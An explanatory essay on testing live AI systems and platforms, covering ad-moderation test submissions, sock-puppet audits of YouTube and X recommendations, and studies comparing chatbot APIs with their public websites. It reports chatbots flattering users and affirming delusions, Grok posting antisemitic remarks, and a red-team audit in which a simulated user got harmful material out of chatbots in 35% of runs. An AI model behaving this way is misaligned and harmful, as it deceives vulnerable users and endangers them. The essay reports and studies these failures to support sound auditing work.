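# Testing Live AI Systems Without Causing the Harm Under Test

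## Live tests and the people they can harm

A live audit tests an AI system while it is serving the public, rather than a copy in a laboratory. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups and public bodies audit the software that approves advertisements, recommends videos, sorts job applications and answers people's questions. The basic method is to feed a system many chosen inputs and work out from the outputs how its hidden parts behave. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) adopts roughly this definition of an algorithm audit. The difficulty is that the most direct way to test whether a system lets harmful material through is to submit harmful material to it.

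In January 2023, days after violent attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions, the campaign group Global Witness wanted to know whether Facebook would accept ads inciting more violence. Facebook reviews ads before they go live, relying mainly on automated technology, according to a company statement quoted in Social Media Today. Outsiders cannot inspect that technology, so Global Witness tested it by submitting sixteen ads. Some called on people to storm government buildings, and others threatened death to supporters of the new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and to their children. Facebook rejected two. Global Witness then deleted its ads before Facebook could publish them.

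Real advertisers also get such ads approved. The Intercept (2023) reported that an ad calling for the assassination of a political activist appeared on Facebook later that year, probably after passing the automated filter. If Global Witness had left its fourteen approved ads in place, it would have added to the problem it was investigating.

Global Witness acted as an external auditor, meaning a researcher, journalist, campaign group or public body that tests a system it neither built nor runs. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) uses the term "adversarial" for independent audits that the system's creators did not commission. Each of Global Witness's ads was a test submission, an item sent in only to see what the system does with it. The ads were also withdrawn tests, because the group deleted them after Facebook's decision and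 before anyone saw them.

Other audits need an invented user more than an invented item. The auditor opens a sock-puppet account, which has a made-up identity, to see how the system treats such a user. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes using computer programs to operate these accounts, though people can also do it by hand. Either way, auditors try to prevent exposure, which means harmful output or material reaching someone outside the test, or someone in it who has not agreed to receive it.

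### The model and the product built on it

Doing all testing in a laboratory before release would avoid most of the harm that live tests can cause. Companies do test their models at that stage, but those models are not quite the same as the systems the public uses.

A model is the trained network that turns a prompt into a response. The public product is the app or website people use, with its filters, hidden instructions, memory and age checks. A developer interface (API) lets programmers' software send requests to the model without the full public product around it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, make the same distinction between "models" and "systems", and found an average accuracy gap of 3.4 percentage points between the two.

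*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports from tests of four chatbots that Meta AI, the chatbot from Facebook's parent company, blocks harmful requests before the model responds. It does this with a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and harmful. An auditor who tested only the underlying model would miss this filter and could easily conclude that the product is more dangerous than it is.

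Hidden instructions can also cause the opposite error. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model had brought back discarded instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed this faulty system prompt, the hidden text that steers a chatbot's replies, and not the underlying language model. Two months earlier Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt then too, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,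 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI had an obvious interest in clearing its model, but if its account is right, even a thorough test of the model alone would have missed the cause of both episodes.

Testers also may not know which model the public is getting. Wang and colleagues note that companies do not generally reveal the exact version behind each chatbot reply, and may send different accounts or requests to different versions without telling anyone. The version can also change over time under the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how far ChatGPT reinforces delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and compared two sets of results from the same API model. In mid-August 2025, it showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour (such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true) as good behaviour (such as pushing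 back or suggesting outside help). By early October, good behaviour was ahead by a similar margin. The comparison covers only fourteen opening prompts, so the exact ratios deserve little trust, but a complete reversal in under two months is hard to attribute to chance. Even an accurate test result can therefore go out of date quickly.

Memory is harder still to test, even in the live product. Wang and colleagues switched it off, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, because otherwise one test conversation could influence the next. Both choices make sense, but they leave memory untested, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that it makes delusions worse.

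Even if a company froze all these layers on release day, it would still have to guess how people would use the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that the possible uses are too varied for anyone to design tests for every failure in advance, so understanding the risk requires looking at real deployments. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

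### Who can be hurt

There are good reasons to test the live product, but doing so could harm people in at least seven groups, some of whom don't use the system.

- The public who see the material. An auditor who posts abuse to test a platform's moderation may put it in front of the very people it insults, as Urman and colleagues warn.
- A person depicted in it. Real children's photographs, altered with AI into sexual images, turned up in paid ads that Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) documents. An auditor who submitted such a picture to test the filter would wrong the child again, even if no member of the public ever saw it.
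- The tester who reads or generates it. Google's Gemini app completed an overdose case file for a fictional 14-year-old in two of six attempts by Steel and colleagues, and whoever runs a test like that has the result on their screen.
- Third parties whose time or money the test uses. Employers read applications from people who do not exist, and advertisers may pay for clicks from fake accounts, a cost that *Ethical Considerations when Employing Fake Identities in OSN for Research* (2013) discusses.
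- People alerted by a false emergency. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent letters to New York restaurants falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress, as Sandvig and colleagues recount.
- Other users, if fake behaviour changes recommendations. A batch of sock-puppet accounts that all watch the same kind of video could, in principle, make the platform recommend it more widely.
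- Everyone, if a published report teaches misuse. Reddit publishes most of its code but keeps one part secret, Sandvig and colleagues point out, because spammers could use it to attack the site's voting. The exact wording that beat a safety filter could be just as useful to the wrong reader.

These harms vary widely in size. Urman and colleagues accept that one extra ad has little effect on a person who sees many in a sitting. Sandvig and colleagues expect that a large platform could absorb the fake data from an audit, but they describe the safe amount as an open research question. The harm was much larger in a 2011 experiment, in which researchers used 102 automated accounts to connect with more than eight thousand real Facebook users, who did not know that the accounts were fake. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recommends that such work undergo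 ethics review and that researchers tell the users the truth afterwards.

Researchers normally ask people's permission first, but they can't do that when auditing how employers treat applicants, because the employers would know they were being observed. Audits "waste the time of people who participate in them, even the innocent", Sandvig and colleagues write, and scholars have tolerated this because the evidence matters so much. That justifies audits only when the question is important. The restaurant letters were for a study of customer service, and Columbia's own dean called it "an egregious error in judgment".

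Christian Sandvig argued in a 2021 talk that audits of online platforms should be less controversial than audits of landlords or recruiters. A landlord loses working hours to a fake enquiry, while a giant platform would probably not notice one. Urman and colleagues object that this argument counts the platform's losses but not the harm to its users. Online researchers can leave permanent traces, such as fake posts, and careless ones can make users suspicious enough to change their behaviour, which also spoils the next researcher's study. Urman and colleagues add that researchers do not automatically speak for users, since researchers build careers on the results. The objection seems right, but it supports designing audits with users in mind rather than abandoning audits. Similarly, in a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to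 protect good-faith testers, and expected the testers in return to respect privacy and prevent harm to users.

Ethics review may not protect everyone a live test can harm. When Cybersecurity for Democracy planned to submit ads containing death threats before the 2022 US midterm elections, New York University's ethics board reviewed the plan and decided it was not human subjects research. That is reasonable for a test aimed at software, but a board that looks only for human subjects could overlook the tester, or a real person whose face or name appears in a test submission. Deleting an ad before it runs does not protect these people either.

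### Four precautions and what each one costs

Auditors have four basic ways to keep a test from hurting people. They can stop before release, use a harmless substitute, keep all recipients inside the test, or observe real use without intervening. Each precaution removes part of what the auditor wanted to measure, so it can weaken the test's validity, the degree to which its result supports a conclusion about real use. How serious the loss is depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

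Global Witness withdrew its test ads in Brazil before they ran. It learned that Facebook's review had approved fourteen of sixteen violent ads, but not whether a later check would have caught them or how many people would have seen them first. Those gaps matter in practice. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that more than 300 ads with child abuse imagery ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2026 and reached over 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after an outside group alerted it. A withdrawn test cannot measure how many people see the ads or what share is removed later.

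A harmless substitute is material that triggers the process under test but would hurt nobody if it got through. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes an advertising study in which the researchers created Facebook ads only for real job listings and collected no personal information about the people who clicked. Using only real listings barely limits a study of which users see job ads, since those ads are what the auditor wants to track. It would have been useless in Brazil, because a job ad contains nothing that a filter for death threats could detect, and making a substitute more like a real threat also makes it more harmful.

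Keeping all recipients inside the test works well for chatbots, because the recipient is usually the person typing. Kirgis and colleagues had a second language model, Kimi K2, play a troubled user, while research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, so no vulnerable person was exposed to the replies. But the researchers had not calibrated the simulated user against real conversations, and they stopped at 20 turns, far fewer than many real users reach in one session. In one conversation, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while continuing to chat, and ChatGPT-5 kept responding positively. A real person in a crisis would presumably have stopped chatting at some point, so it is difficult to know what this conversation shows about real users.

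The remaining option is to leave the system alone and record what it does. The Tech Transparency Project did this with the abuse ads, which other people had made and paid for. The ads reached real people, but the investigators had not put them there. However, the harm had already happened by the time anyone recorded it. The count of 300 also cannot give a failure rate, because an outsider does not know how many similar ads Meta rejected, whereas Global Witness knew exactly how many it had sent.

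Sandvig and colleagues describe another weakness of recording ordinary users' experiences. The researcher has not assigned anyone to different conditions, so if poorer users get worse search results, there could be several explanations besides the algorithm. People also have to agree to share what they saw, and they are most reluctant where privacy matters most, which makes health and personal finance very hard to study this way.

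## From housing testers to sock-puppet accounts

Researchers who study discrimination faced this causal problem long before anyone audited an algorithm. If Black applicants get fewer job offers than white applicants with similar records, the employer may have seen a difference between them that the researcher could not. The usual solution is an audit study, which uses pretend applicants so that the researcher controls how they differ. Sandvig and colleagues trace the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing.

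The simplest version is paired testing. An auditor finds two people who are as alike as possible except for one trait, such as race, and gives them the same story about their income and the flat they want. They visit the same landlord separately, and each writes down what the landlord offered. A single pair of visits proves little, because someone could have rented the flat between them. The auditor therefore repeats the test, often with many landlords, and counts how many times each tester got the better treatment. The result is the gap between the two counts, which should be small if race made no difference.

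In March 1978 a fair-housing group in Richmond, Virginia, had two testers ask Havens Realty about flats on the same three days. By their account, the company told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no vacancies, but told Kent Willis, who was white, that it did. They sued, and a trial court dismissed their claims, partly because it thought they lacked standing, meaning an injury of their own to sue over. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a tester in Coleman's position did have standing. The Fair Housing Act promised truthful information about housing to "any person", so it did not matter that Coleman might have expected a lie and did not want a flat. Willis could not sue as a tester because the company had told him the truth.

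After that decision, testers could sue over lies landlords had told them, as well as give evidence for real applicants. Coleman could not pursue her own claim as a tester, because the U.S. Supreme Court also found that it had missed the Act's 180-day deadline. The Court's reasoning depends on the wording of a housing law, so it gives no similar right to someone testing a video feed.

### One CV, two names

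Two human testers are never identical. Researchers match them on height, age, dialect and hairstyle, and train them for days, but an employer may still react to a difference that nobody thought to match. The testers also know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave in ways that confirm its hypothesis. They are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can determine the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people, a method called a correspondence study.

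In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious CVs. They based these on CVs that job seekers had posted online, but removed the names and contact details and moved the Boston careers to Chicago and vice versa. This kept the CVs realistic without copying any real person's. To choose names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for names much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not read as Black.

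Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. One stronger and one weaker CV had a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other two had a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a consistent difference in the replies had to come from the names.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

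About 83% of the ads produced no callback for anyone, so the result comes from the remaining 220. Employers favoured the white-sounding names in 111 of these and the Black-sounding names in 46, and treated them equally in 63. The test stopped at the callback to spare employers from interviewing people who did not exist, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could not measure who would have got the job or what it would have paid.

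Judging by the callback rates, employers who had not agreed to take part tried to arrange interviews with about 390 invented people. Some real applicants may have waited longer for a call as a result. Sandvig and colleagues add that researchers run such audits to show that the unwitting participants behaved badly or even broke the law, and that many published audits do not mention telling them afterwards. The usual defence is that the evidence is important enough to excuse the deception. This draws on the Belmont Report, the founding statement of US research ethics, which treats ethical research as a weighing of risks and benefits. The defence seems sound here, because each employer lost only a little time and no survey would have got honest answers. Academic audits also tend to report how common discrimination is without identifying the employers.

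An audit of an online platform can't give the company that anonymity. When one company handles nearly all of a country's web searches, a study of search engines there identifies the company. Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to fight back.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for an algorithm audit. In one, the code audit, researchers read the program itself, so the company must share it, either voluntarily or because a law requires it to. In 1984, for example, US regulators made American Airlines disclose how its booking system ranked flights, after the company had arranged for its own flights to appear first. One proposal would show the code only to trusted experts, to keep it from helping spammers. Even the experts might not learn much, because what a ranking program does depends on the data it receives. Expert programmers have also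 publicly disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code does.

In a non-invasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary people what a platform showed them, or collect their searches and results with permission. This requires a large and varied group of volunteers, and preferably software to record what the volunteers see, because people's accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable. The audit doesn't disturb the platform, so the main risk is to the volunteers' privacy.

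In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and saves the answers, without behaving like a normal user. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to find that Netflix had sorted its films into 76,897 categories by 2014. Scraping requires little more than a script and a public website, and the risk falls mostly on the researcher, since companies often forbid it.

A sock-puppet audit needs accounts or browsers that pass for a real user's. It suits sensitive subjects because a puppet can search as a poor person or someone with HIV would, without any real person having to reveal anything. But the puppets also feed false data into a system that other people use.

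The last design, the crowdsourced audit, uses paid or volunteer testers instead of programs. It needs many testers, perhaps hired through an online marketplace for small tasks. They see whatever the platform shows, which hardly matters for hotel searches but would matter a lot in a test of videos about self-harm. Sandvig and colleagues still thought this design the most promising, because US law seemed likely to treat a hired person more leniently than a program doing the same thing. They called that difference absurd, and they doubted that sock-puppet audits would be workable in many important cases. Researchers used sock puppets anyway, and eight years later *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reported on an audit with 100,000 of them.

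### Giving a puppet a past

A recommendation feed depends on the user's past activity, and a new account has none. To see what a committed conservative sees, an auditor first has to get the platform to treat the sock-puppet account as one. Researchers call this training the puppet, though it is unrelated to training an AI model.

The passive approach is to have the puppet watch videos, as in the audit by Haroon and colleagues. Each puppet was an automated web browser with one of five political leanings, from left to right. It watched 100 randomly chosen videos with that leaning, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the recommendations on its YouTube homepage. They also started it on a fixed video and had it follow the "up next" suggestion up to 20 times, as YouTube's autoplay would.

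These puppets did not log in, because nobody could create 100,000 Google accounts by hand, and YouTube can personalise its suggestions through browser cookies alone. Smaller studies can use more convincing identities. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), the researchers gave each of 360 bots a new Google account, a common American name and its own phone number. Every bot posed as a man between 30 and 40. This uniformity makes the political groups easy to compare, but the study can't show whether YouTube treats a 60-year-old woman differently.

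Active puppets also like posts, follow accounts or open replies, which gives the platform more information about their supposed tastes. Researchers can also use puppets to test whether a feed will change back. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, each puppet first filled its recommendations with a topic and then repeated a single strategy to remove it, such as watching mainstream, politically neutral news.

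### What the algorithm adds to the user's own choices

The 2022 version of the 100,000-puppet study concluded that YouTube led partisan users to increasingly radical videos. On a scale from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative, the typical homepage video scored 0.29 for a right-wing puppet and −0.25 for a left-wing one. As the right-wing puppets followed recommendations, the average score of the right-wing videos they encountered rose from 0.78 to 0.83. This increase of 0.05 is small for what Haroon and colleagues called radicalisation.

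The peer-reviewed version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), made more careful claims. It found no meaningful rise in how extreme the recommended videos were, though YouTube still offered partisans videos from their own side. It also found that a growing share of videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise troubling channels as the trail of recommendations went on, especially for right-leaning puppets.

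Neither version shows what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. A keen partisan might find even more partisan videos by searching for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to make that comparison. The experiment used real viewing histories that the ratings company Nielsen had collected from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans. For each of 125 histories, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four bots.

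After that the bots went separate ways. One continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: always take the top "up next" suggestion, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video for partisanship, according to its channel, and calculated:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

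A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube's suggestions alone would have supplied. The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for those with more far-right videos in their history. The heaviest far-right viewers would have seen milder videos if they had followed YouTube's suggestions.

In another experiment, the bots built up a far-right viewing history and then switched to videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

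The subtraction can't fully separate a person's own tastes from the algorithm's influence. Panel members had been using YouTube with its recommendations on, so earlier suggestions may have helped form the tastes that the experiment counts as their own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had only desktop histories. The group of heaviest far-right viewers had only 17 histories.

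The two studies conflict less than they appear to. YouTube can recommend partisan videos to a partisan who would have watched even more of them without its suggestions. The first result is useful for deciding whether YouTube should recommend conspiracy channels at all, and the second for judging whether YouTube is to blame for a viewer's politics. Both results describe a past version of YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, and they warn that their results applied only to YouTube as it had been since a major change to its recommendations in 2019.

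Newer feed audits still have to separate the algorithm's effect from other causes. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports that bots on TikTok received feeds skewed towards Republican videos. Those videos might have been more popular, so the researchers compared the real feeds with a model of what the bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on figures such as views, likes and shares. The comparison can use only the figures that TikTok shows to outsiders.

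A sock-puppet account has no opinions, so it can't show how a feed changes a viewer's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested this on human participants with two altered versions of YouTube's recommendation network. After each video, one version offered mainly videos from the same political side, and the other offered an even mix. The slanted version did little to polarise people, but each participant chose at most five videos in one session, which is far less exposure than years of daily use.

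### AI agents as puppets

A program that watches 100 conservative videos in a row doesn't behave much like a real conservative. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to choose the puppets' actions. They ran their test on X for 24 days, starting with the US presidential election on 5 November 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

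The researchers created 14 personas from census figures and a Pew Research Center survey that sorts Americans into political types. A prompt gave each persona an age, gender, race, education, home city and set of political views. When X showed a persona's account a post, the researchers' software sent the post's text and the persona's prompt to GPT-4o. The model chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and the software carried out the choice in a web browser.

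All accounts with the same persona used the same prompt, but the profiles they presented to X varied. Some matched the persona, while others differed from it in apparent age, gender or location. If X then treated accounts with different profiles differently on average, the difference could not have originated in their behaviour. This is a form of paired testing that controls behaviour more closely than any two human testers could.

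The paper's abstract gives the scale of the study as 1,120 accounts, but that was the planned number. Many accounts failed X's verification checks, and only 826 ran. These recorded more than 200,000 views of posts. Each account spent half its sessions on the "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects, and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

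Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, and posts that set groups against each other were 32% more common. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed, so the increase brings them to a little over 5%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, while right-leaning ones saw no clear change. Right-leaning posts were over 20% more common for both groups, and left-leaning posts were 17% less common for right-leaning personas. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds and can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

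The profile tests were less conclusive. Averaged over all personas, no effect of age, gender or location remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some personas seemed to get different treatment, though in different directions. Of 252 individual results, 26 were significant at the usual threshold, when chance would produce about 13. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory.

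The agents were also odd users. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, probably far more than most people do, and judged each post with no memory of the one before. Morosini and colleagues answer that the agents don't have to be perfect imitations, because any quirk shared by two accounts with the same persona cancels out when the two accounts are compared. That is a good defence of the profile tests, but it works less well for the comparison of feeds, as they partly concede, because X was choosing posts for users with these odd habits.

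### What puppets do to other people's feeds

Morosini and colleagues address the risk to other users in a single footnote. They say that they obtained an exception from their ethics board and that the agents posted nothing of their own, which "minimizes impact on other users' experience". They also worked with a law clinic and cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case about researchers who break terms of service.

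Not posting was a sensible limit, but the agents still gave out 14,095 likes. At about 17 per account, these would have had little effect on X as a whole, but they may have been concentrated on certain posts. Dozens of accounts shared each persona, and the researchers had set GPT-4o to vary its answers as little as possible, so accounts that saw the same post would tend to react the same way. A little-known author could have received a burst of likes from fake accounts in the weeks after an election.

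Watching a video is less intrusive than liking it, but sock puppets can do much more of it. The 100,000 YouTube puppets played videos 9.9 million times during training, from a pool of fewer than 24,000 videos, an average of about 418 plays each. A clip from a major news channel would not gain much from 418 half-minute views, but an obscure clip might. YouTube may give little weight to short views from users who have not logged in, but outsiders cannot find out whether it does.

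Some researchers erase their test accounts' activity so that the next test starts fresh. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* deleted all of its puppets' YouTube activity at the end of each run, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared the watch history of their accounts before reusing them. This may also help the public, but only if YouTube removes the deleted views from whatever totals shape other people's recommendations.

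A more dependable precaution is to use fewer puppets. Hosseinmardi and colleagues answered a harder question about cause with a little over 150 accounts and about 200,000 video plays, roughly 2% of what the larger study used for training alone. Sandvig and colleagues suggested in 2014 that researchers work out the minimum amount of data needed to detect a serious bias, which an auditor can estimate before starting. Measuring the puppets' effect on other users is much harder because it requires comparing those users' feeds with and without the puppets, which only the platform could do properly.

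Morosini and colleagues suggest, however, that future agents could write posts and replies, so that the platform would respond to them more as it does to real people. They accept that this would need much more careful ethics review. Real users who read and answered the agents' posts would be taking part in an experiment they had not agreed to join.

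## Testing the developer interface instead of the public product

An auditor can avoid disturbing other people's feeds by sending questions to a model through its API, which returns the replies only to the auditor. API tests are also cheap. Steel and colleagues paid roughly $42 for about 26,000 API requests in their audit of four chatbots. Most researchers therefore test chatbots this way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers relied mainly on the API.

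However, an API test leaves out much of the public product, and so can give the wrong idea of it.

### What an API request skips

Suppose a 15-year-old types a message into ChatGPT. OpenAI may already have estimated her age from signals such as how old her account is and when she uses it. If the estimate is under 18 or unclear, stricter settings apply. The product also chooses which model answers, and may move a sensitive conversation to a model that reasons for longer. It adds hidden instructions and perhaps details from her earlier chats. A filter may block her message or the reply, and the product may add a crisis line number.

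A programmer who sends the same message through the API bypasses most of this. The programmer chooses the model, writes any instructions, and decides whether to include earlier messages. The age estimate applies to ChatGPT accounts, so it doesn't affect API requests.

Filters are less predictable. Steel and colleagues note that Google's API still runs a child-safety filter, while OpenAI offers developers its filter as a separate service. So an API test doesn't quite test the bare model either. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reports that Google had put election safeguards on Gemini's website but not on its API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic differences between the websites and APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini in how they handled sensitive statements. According to Klem and Peters, the websites were stricter.

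### The same questions by both routes

Wang and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a test uses the developer interface or the public product by putting identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring method. Six covered general abilities such as science, school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy.

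Besides switching off memory, the researchers opened new accounts and started a new chat for each question. They also switched off web search, except on Gemini, which had no such setting, so they asked it not to search. Their software prepared each question on both routes, waited until every session was ready and submitted them all within seconds. This made a model update unlikely to affect only one side of the comparison. They ran everything five times, rotating the accounts, and removed the websites' formatting before scoring the answers.

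All seven chatbots were less accurate on the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The API was also more consistent. If the researchers asked the same question twice, the chance that both answers were right or both were wrong was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the website.

The accuracy gap was about a third of a point for science questions but nearly 12 points for sycophancy. The sycophancy test uses quarrels that people described on Reddit when asking whether they were in the wrong. The chatbot judges each quarrel twice, once as told by each side, and fails if it tells both people that they did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 73% of the time through the API but 44% on the website. An API test would therefore give a good idea of how much science these chatbots know, but could be badly wrong about how readily they take a user's side, which safety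 auditors usually care about more.

Auditors can't adjust their API results by a fixed amount to match the public product, because the public product can be either better or worse than the API. Klem and Peters ran the same kind of sycophancy test on 1,000 quarrels. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, told both sides that they were right 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% on its website. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic on their websites.

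Even the two studies of sycophancy disagree about ChatGPT. Klem and Peters found version 5.3 about 24 points more sycophantic by this test on the website than through the developer interface, while Wang and colleagues found it 3 points less sycophantic on the website, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which OpenAI sells to businesses, so the two teams may have tested different products.

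Other tests have produced similar reversals. Kirgis and colleagues studied long conversations about delusions and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It also suggested outside help about 40 times more often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and ChatGPT behaved worse. OpenAI's documentation presents both API models as a way to evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website.

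### Why changing the settings doesn't close the gap

A researcher can try to make the API behave more like the website by adding similar instructions and adjusting the settings. Wang and colleagues tried both. Their instructions came from copies of the companies' hidden prompts that were circulating online, and these copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

Adding these prompts raised the variability of the API's answers to about the website's level, but it barely changed the accuracy gap. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied prompt made the match much worse for GPT-5.3 Instant on a common-sense test, where the model scored 91% on the website, 88% through the plain API, and only 63% through the API with the prompt.

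The researchers also varied how randomly the models chose words, which had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight comparisons. Changing how long the models reasoned had a significant effect in one of eight. These trials covered only four models and two benchmarks, but Klem and Peters similarly found that removing as much randomness as the API allowed did not change their conclusions.

The most likely explanation is that the API's settings don't control whatever causes the gap. A researcher can't switch on ChatGPT's private filters, reproduce its method of choosing a model, or check whether a copied prompt is the current one. The website might also run a different model.

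Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing three accounts on each service, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. The time of day made almost no difference either. These checks make it less likely that a few unlucky accounts caused the gap, but they can't rule out a company giving everyone on the website a different model from the one behind the API, because all three accounts would then show the same result. The researchers matched the models by published name and acknowledge that they could not verify the match.

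Testing the website also takes far longer. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a company's own limit. This reduced the load on the companies' servers and the chance that the companies would detect and block the automated browsers. At that pace, one account would need about six days of continuous use to ask one chatbot every question five times, even after the researchers had cut the general-ability tests from 28,659 questions to 858.

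### The McGill audit

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University, tested for harmful answers directly. They took their categories of harm from Bill C-34, an online safety bill that the Canadian government introduced in June 2026. A language model played a determined user who spent up to 20 messages trying to get harmful material out of each chatbot, in English or French. Another model scored the replies and counted a run as a success for the simulated user only if the material was convincing and specific.

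The simulated user succeeded in 145 of 420 runs, or 35%. This is not the chance that an ordinary person would receive such material, because the simulated user was trying hard to get it. It also averages very different products, each tested in 60 runs by each available route:

| Product | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

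The small differences for Gemini and Claude could easily be chance, but ChatGPT's is large. The website's protections may have stopped more than a third of the harmful answers, though the website and the API also used different models. The API runs used GPT-5.3-chat, while the website gave the researchers' free account the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the rest. The smaller model might refuse more often or write vaguer answers, which would score lower. Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the protections from the effect of the model. They also sent their API requests through a broker, OpenRouter, which may not always use the company's own servers.

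The same problem affects Gemini. Its website used the model from the API test in 60% of runs and a lighter one in the rest. Steel and colleagues conclude that the website adds essentially no protection. They may be right, but the website and API totals could also be similar if the lighter model were easier to manipulate and the website's protections offset that.

Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of runs, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours, so its 5% is less impressive than it looks. A chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score, because the audit did not measure how often each product wrongly refused harmless requests.

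### Why repeated runs disagreed

Steel and colleagues tried each combination of product, route, language and harmful goal up to three times. In 27% of the 140 combinations, the simulated user succeeded at least once and failed at least once. One reason is that chatbots choose their words partly at random. The simulated user did too, so it wrote different messages in each run. On the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the model could also change. Measuring how much each of these contributed would require replaying exactly the same messages, which Steel and colleagues leave for later work.

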